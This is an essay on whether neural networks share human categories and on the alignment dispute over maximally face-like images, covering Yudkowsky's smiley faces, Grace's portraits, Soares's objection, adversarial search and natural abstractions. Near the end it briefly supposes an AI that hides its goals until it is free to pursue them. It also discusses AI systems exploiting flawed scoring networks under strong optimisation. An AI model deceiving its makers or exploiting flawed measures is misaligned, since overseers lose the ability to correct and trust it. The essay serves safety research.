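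If Buckner is right, a network can categorize things differently from us without being wrong. This supports treating its category as legitimate, but makes it less likely that we and the network share a concept. A category based on patterns no person can see may be useful and still not be what people mean by "dog".

### What each standard would test

Churchland's standard requires comparing distances, and ordinary photographs are not enough for that comparison. Two systems can agree about every ordinary animal while using different features, as the cat with elephant skin showed. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about mechanisms. The test should therefore include pictures in which the features conflict, as they do in that cat. To address Shea's point about purple, researchers should also report the match for each category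 separately.

To apply Fodor and Lepore's standard, researchers need to test how a system combines concepts. They could check whether a system that labels something a pet fish also labels it a fish, and whether it can recognise combinations it never trained on. They should test membership and typicality separately, because a system that shares our concept of an odd number may rate 447 as a poor example but must still classify it as odd. Researchers can't run these tests on an ordinary image classifier, because its probabilities add up to one. It can't give a goldfish 90 per cent for both "pet" and "fish".

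A test of reference has to change the facts about a thing while keeping its appearance the same. Most people would say that a perfect robot copy of a dog is not a dog. An image classifier cannot pass this test because it must give identical pictures of the dog and the robot the same score. Researchers can tell a language model about the robot, and check whether it changes its later answers after an expert corrects it. However, the model may be repeating answers from philosophy texts, where elms and arthritis are stock examples.

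Researchers could test a network against the weaker standard by giving it the questions from Marti's experiment. If its answers placed it in one of the human groups, its answers about finches would differ from people's no more than people's answers differ from each other. The 36 questions only compare familiar animals, though, so the test would also need some of the strange images from the earlier experiments. People would presumably agree that a square of static is not a seal, even if they disagree about whether seals are graceful.

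## The dispute over the most face-like image in AI alignment

People who work on AI alignment have a practical reason to ask whether a network shares our categories. If a powerful AI system chose its actions by how highly a network scored the results, any difference between the network's category of a good result and ours could be disastrous. In 2022, an argument about this depended on whether the most face-like image a network can find looks like a face.

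### Tiny smiling faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, would recognise expressions better than we do and wouldn't mistake tiny pictures for them.

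In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered that labelled examples don't determine a category. He told a story, which may not be true, about researchers who trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified a hundred photographs held back from training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

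He also calculates that a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic training set leaves a vast number of these divisions possible, and the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some categories over others. The count alone is weak evidence that a network will get smiles wrong, because it is just as large for dogs, which networks recognise well in new photographs.

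Yudkowsky's stronger point is about things that don't exist yet. Suppose the training data contain smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, and the machine later encounters molecular smiley faces. A category that includes them fits the training data as well as one that excludes them. People exclude them because they know what they want the machine to do, but nobody used that knowledge to label the photographs. Yudkowsky concludes that the real problem is communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully specify.

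He adds that even a perfect category of human smiles wouldn't be enough, since a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard's reply doesn't answer this objection, because a machine that recognises smiles perfectly would still count those as smiles.

### Faces without noses

Yudkowsky had also argued that value is fragile, meaning that leaving one component out of a description of human values could ruin the future. A powerful AI that valued good experiences but had nothing like boredom, for example, might repeat the same perfect moment for ever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight generated portraits, which she did not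 select, and all of them look normal. (She did once see a face made of neon green goo.)

She compares a person who forgets boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who forgets the nose when drawing a face. A system that learns from many examples should make smaller errors, which may be harmless. People's values probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, so a future shaped by a slightly misaligned AI could be no worse than one shaped by somebody else's values.

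An invented example supports her distinction between leaving something out and getting it slightly wrong. Suppose a future is worth √(ab), where a is the share of resources spent on variety, b is the share spent on pleasure, and the two add up to 1. The best future spends half on each and is worth 0.5. Now suppose an AI maximises

aʷ · b¹⁻ʷ

which leads it to spend a share w on variety. If w is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the future is worth 0.497, or 99.5 per cent of the best possible value. If w is 0, it is worth nothing. A small error in the weights does little harm even though the AI maximises its mistaken formula as far as it can.

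But the AI also needs a way to recognise variety. If its measure counts television static as variety, and static is easier to produce than anything people would find interesting, the AI will use that share to make static. The future is then worth nothing, even if w is exactly 0.5. Grace's portraits are evidence against missing components and badly wrong weights, but weaker evidence against this kind of error, because nobody searched for strange images that the network would classify as faces.

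### Typical faces and highest scores

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to this part of Grace's post in a tweet: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AIs can work out what a face is, but that the most face-like thing they could produce would not look much like a human face.

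In the discussion that followed on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called this request confused. The image generator StyleGAN makes each picture from a list of numbers, called latents, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The commenter posted the picture that one version of StyleGAN makes from that list, which was an ordinary face. The commenter guessed that Soares meant the image that maximises a classifier's face score, but objected that people don't use such models that way.

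The picture is reasonable evidence that the centre of StyleGAN's latent space resembles a human prototype, but it isn't necessarily the most probable picture, because a generator can turn many different lists into nearly the same picture. The commenter's claim that the method also works for diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, is more doubtful. Thawatdamrongkit (2026) notes in *Diffusion Mental Averages* that averaging pictures by meaning is straightforward with generators like StyleGAN, but that diffusion models lack the explicit compact space this requires.

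Defenders of Soares answered that typical members are irrelevant when a system pursues a goal. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest on quality, not the most probable one, which might just repeat the same word. An AI that chooses between plans would likewise look for the highest-scoring plan, so the relevant image is the one that gets the highest score from the scoring network.

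StyleGAN is trained with a discriminator, a scoring network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real photographs. Some commenters expected the image that maximises its score to look horrifying, although one admitted they had not tried it. They are probably right, since similar searches on ordinary classifiers often produce static, and even a perfect classifier's highest-scoring input can be far from typical. But the discriminator's score is an imperfect measure of how face-like an image is, because the network only learns to tell photographs from its own generator's pictures.

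Human vision might not pass Soares's test either. One commenter guessed that an image that maximally excited a person's face-detection circuitry would look strange too. The monkey experiments offer some support, since people rarely saw faces in the images evolved to excite face neurons. However, a single neuron's response is not equivalent to a person's whole category of faces. A strange maximum is therefore weak evidence that a network's category is unlike ours, but it is still a good reason not to let a powerful system act on that maximum.

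### How a search finds rare errors

Suppose a network scores plans correctly except for one in a million, which is terrible but gets the highest score of all. A system that picks a plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a terrible one. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random plans has a chance of about 0.1 per cent. The chance rises to 63 per cent with a million plans and 99.995 per cent with ten million, even though the network is equally accurate in every case.

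Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, agrees with Grace that leaving one thing out now seems less likely. Language models, for example, put size before colour when ordering English adjectives, without anyone programming the rule. But he writes that a function that is right virtually all the time on natural inputs isn't safe if it drives an enormous search for unnatural inputs.

Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows how hard such errors can be to detect. They trained a network to tell which of two high-dimensional spheres a point lies on, where the spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on ten million new ones. But its boundary between the spheres was an ellipsoid with most axes either too short or too long, so the network had to misclassify some points on the spheres.

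An invented version with 500 dimensions shows how this can happen. The network squares each coordinate of a point, multiplies half of the squares by 0.5 and the other half by 1.1, and adds up the results. It classifies the point as inner if the total is below 1. A random point's squared coordinates are spread fairly evenly over both halves, so the average weight is about 0.8. The total is then about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 0.8 × 1.3², or about 1.35, on the outer one, so the network classifies both points correctly. It would misclassify a random point only if the total were more than ten standard deviations from its average. But an inner point on an axis with weight 1.1 has a total of 1.1, and an outer point on an axis with weight 0.5 has a total of 0.845. The network misclassifies both, and a search would find such points easily.

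Researchers already disagreed in 2018 about whether training can remove these errors. Yudkowsky expected "weird squiggles" in anything produced by gradient descent, the usual training method. He thought a powerful intelligence would still be able to find them by the time anyone built human-level AI, and that realistic amounts of extra computing power would not remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought adversarial training would probably work with enough network capacity and data, though classifying every altered image correctly would take more of both than classifying most of them correctly.

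Davis leans tentatively towards Christiano, mainly because of Gaziv's experiment, in which changes designed to fool a robust classifier also changed what people saw. Later results are less encouraging. In 2026, researchers found natural-looking images that people classified consistently but robust classifiers often misclassified, and even the most robust of Salvatore's networks mostly accepted images that looked like noise.

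A commenter on Davis's post raises a more basic problem. Adversarial training needs a rule about which changes an attacker may make and the correct answer for each changed input. Engineers assume that a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. No similar rule covers the plans of a superintelligence, which could change almost anything. Asking people to label every unusual plan would be slow, and Gaziv's experiment suggests that people can be misled too.

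### Combining a generator with a score

Some commenters thought that an AI could avoid the strange maximum by searching only among plausible plans. Their model was classifier guidance, a way of steering a diffusion model towards a category. At each step, the program changes the picture x in roughly the direction

∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log p(face | x)

The first term makes the picture more probable as a picture, and the second makes a classifier more confident that it shows a face. The user sets s, the strength of the second term. With s = 1, the sum points towards pictures that are probable *given* that they show a face, as with the better prior in the two-class example. With a very large s, the second term dominates, and the process approaches the search Soares had in mind.

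An example with a single variable, x, shows the trade-off. Suppose the generator's pictures follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the logarithm of the classifier's probability rises by 1 for each unit of x. Guidance of strength s then moves the centre of the curve from 0 to s. At s = 1, the guided pictures are still fairly ordinary, but at s = 5 they centre on a value that only about one in 3.5 million unguided pictures would reach or exceed.

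A planner could work the same way, with a model of plausible futures replacing the picture generator and a measure of how good each future is replacing the classifier. A sceptical commenter objected that such a planner is safe because it stays close to typical futures. Very good futures may look strange to us today, the commenter argued, so the planner would either miss them or need guidance so strong that the errors would return. A defender replied that the planner could retrain its model on its own simulated plans, so that the model gradually rated unfamiliar plans as more plausible.

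The sceptic predicted that if engineers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except those with faces, using a classifier to get good faces out of it would be very fiddly or impossible. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this. Failure with an ordinary classifier wouldn't settle much, because other scoring networks might do better. Robust classifiers and CLIP have produced recognisable pictures without any generator, though with other constraints on the search. The experimenters would also have to decide whether to exclude statues, dolls and dogs, since the generator could learn much of what it needs from their faces.

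### Knowing a category and acting on it

Much of the disagreement arose because people were defending different claims. Grace's portraits support the claim that a network can represent a complicated human category. Soares questions whether a score for that category remains reliable when something searches hard for the highest-scoring input. A further question is whether an AI that represents the category well would act on it.

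A system can represent a category well without scoring examples of it reliably. StyleGAN makes convincing faces even if the image that maximises its discriminator's score is horrifying. A good representation also does not determine what a system does. Grace accepts that training might accidentally produce an AI that understands its makers' goals and pretends to share them until it is free to pursue its own. She says its values could then be almost anything.

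Several commenters said that alignment researchers had always expected AI to know what people value, and had worried that it wouldn't care. Others pointed to *Magical Categories*, which describes the real problem as communication. If networks can learn "good" from examples better than seemed likely in 2008, part of that problem has become easier. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that timing matters, because engineers have to direct a system toward the right category while they can still change its goals, and the system may not understand the category well enough until later.

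A commenter called TurnTrout tried Yudkowsky's example on a language model, which didn't classify the molecular smiley face as a smile. He took this as evidence against the essay. Another commenter replied that a model trained to give answers people rate highly would give this answer anyway. The answer suggests that the model represents the boundary Yudkowsky was worried about, although its training data may have included discussions of molecular smiley faces. The answer doesn't show how the model would score the results of a long search for smiles, or what the model would do if it could make them.

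Another weakness in the analogy between faces and values came up when Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed Grace's post. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but they often can't tell whether a plan is good. A network trained on their judgments might therefore learn which plans *look* good to people. Erdil adds that one bad portrait in a million does almost no harm and helps engineers correct the generator, while one bad decision by a powerful AI could be catastrophic.

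### Natural and convergent abstractions

Some alignment researchers hope that the structure of the world makes certain categories easy to discover. They use "abstraction" to mean a short summary that keeps only the information needed for predictions. For example, an astronomer predicting a planet's orbit can treat the star as a single point with a mass. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind will settle on the same abstractions, because these are the summaries that predict what happens elsewhere in the world.

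If the hypothesis is true, an AI that learns to predict the world should learn about trees, people and perhaps what people value. *Convergence of abstractions* describes the hope that engineers could then build a fairly simple system that "points" to the AI's representation of human values and optimises for it, but calls this far from a sufficient plan. Wentworth has given a probability of at least 85 per cent that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less sure about human values themselves. Even if human values were a natural abstraction, that wouldn't answer Soares's objection, because the system would still have to optimise for a network's representation of them, which could contain errors.

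The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed on LessWrong in 2026, is more modest. It says that learners with similar data and pressures should develop similar abstractions, but that these may differ if the design, the training or the strength of optimisation changes. The analogy is with sharks and dolphins, which look alike because both evolved to swim fast through water. Squid hunt in the same seas but have no backbone, and they look quite different. On this view, a network can classify photographs of apples as people do, yet the image it scores as most apple-like can still look wrong to us.

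The proposal's main example is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier, which processes each picture at several resolutions. People can make sense of the changes to a picture that switch the classifier's label from "cloud" to "mountain", which suggests that human-like categories depend partly on a network's design. The example is weaker than the proposal implies, because Zhang's group also found damaging changes that made no sense to people.

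The two hypotheses have different implications for AI that seems to have learned what "good" means. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, found a general and possibly natural abstraction of goodness. If they are right, relying on that abstraction is safer. If the abstraction is only convergent, it may match ours in nearly every conversation and still fail under strong optimisation, including further training. Agreement between today's models and people doesn't show which is true, because the models learned from human writing and photographs. A better test would compare systems with very different data and designs, using both ordinary inputs and inputs chosen by a strong search.
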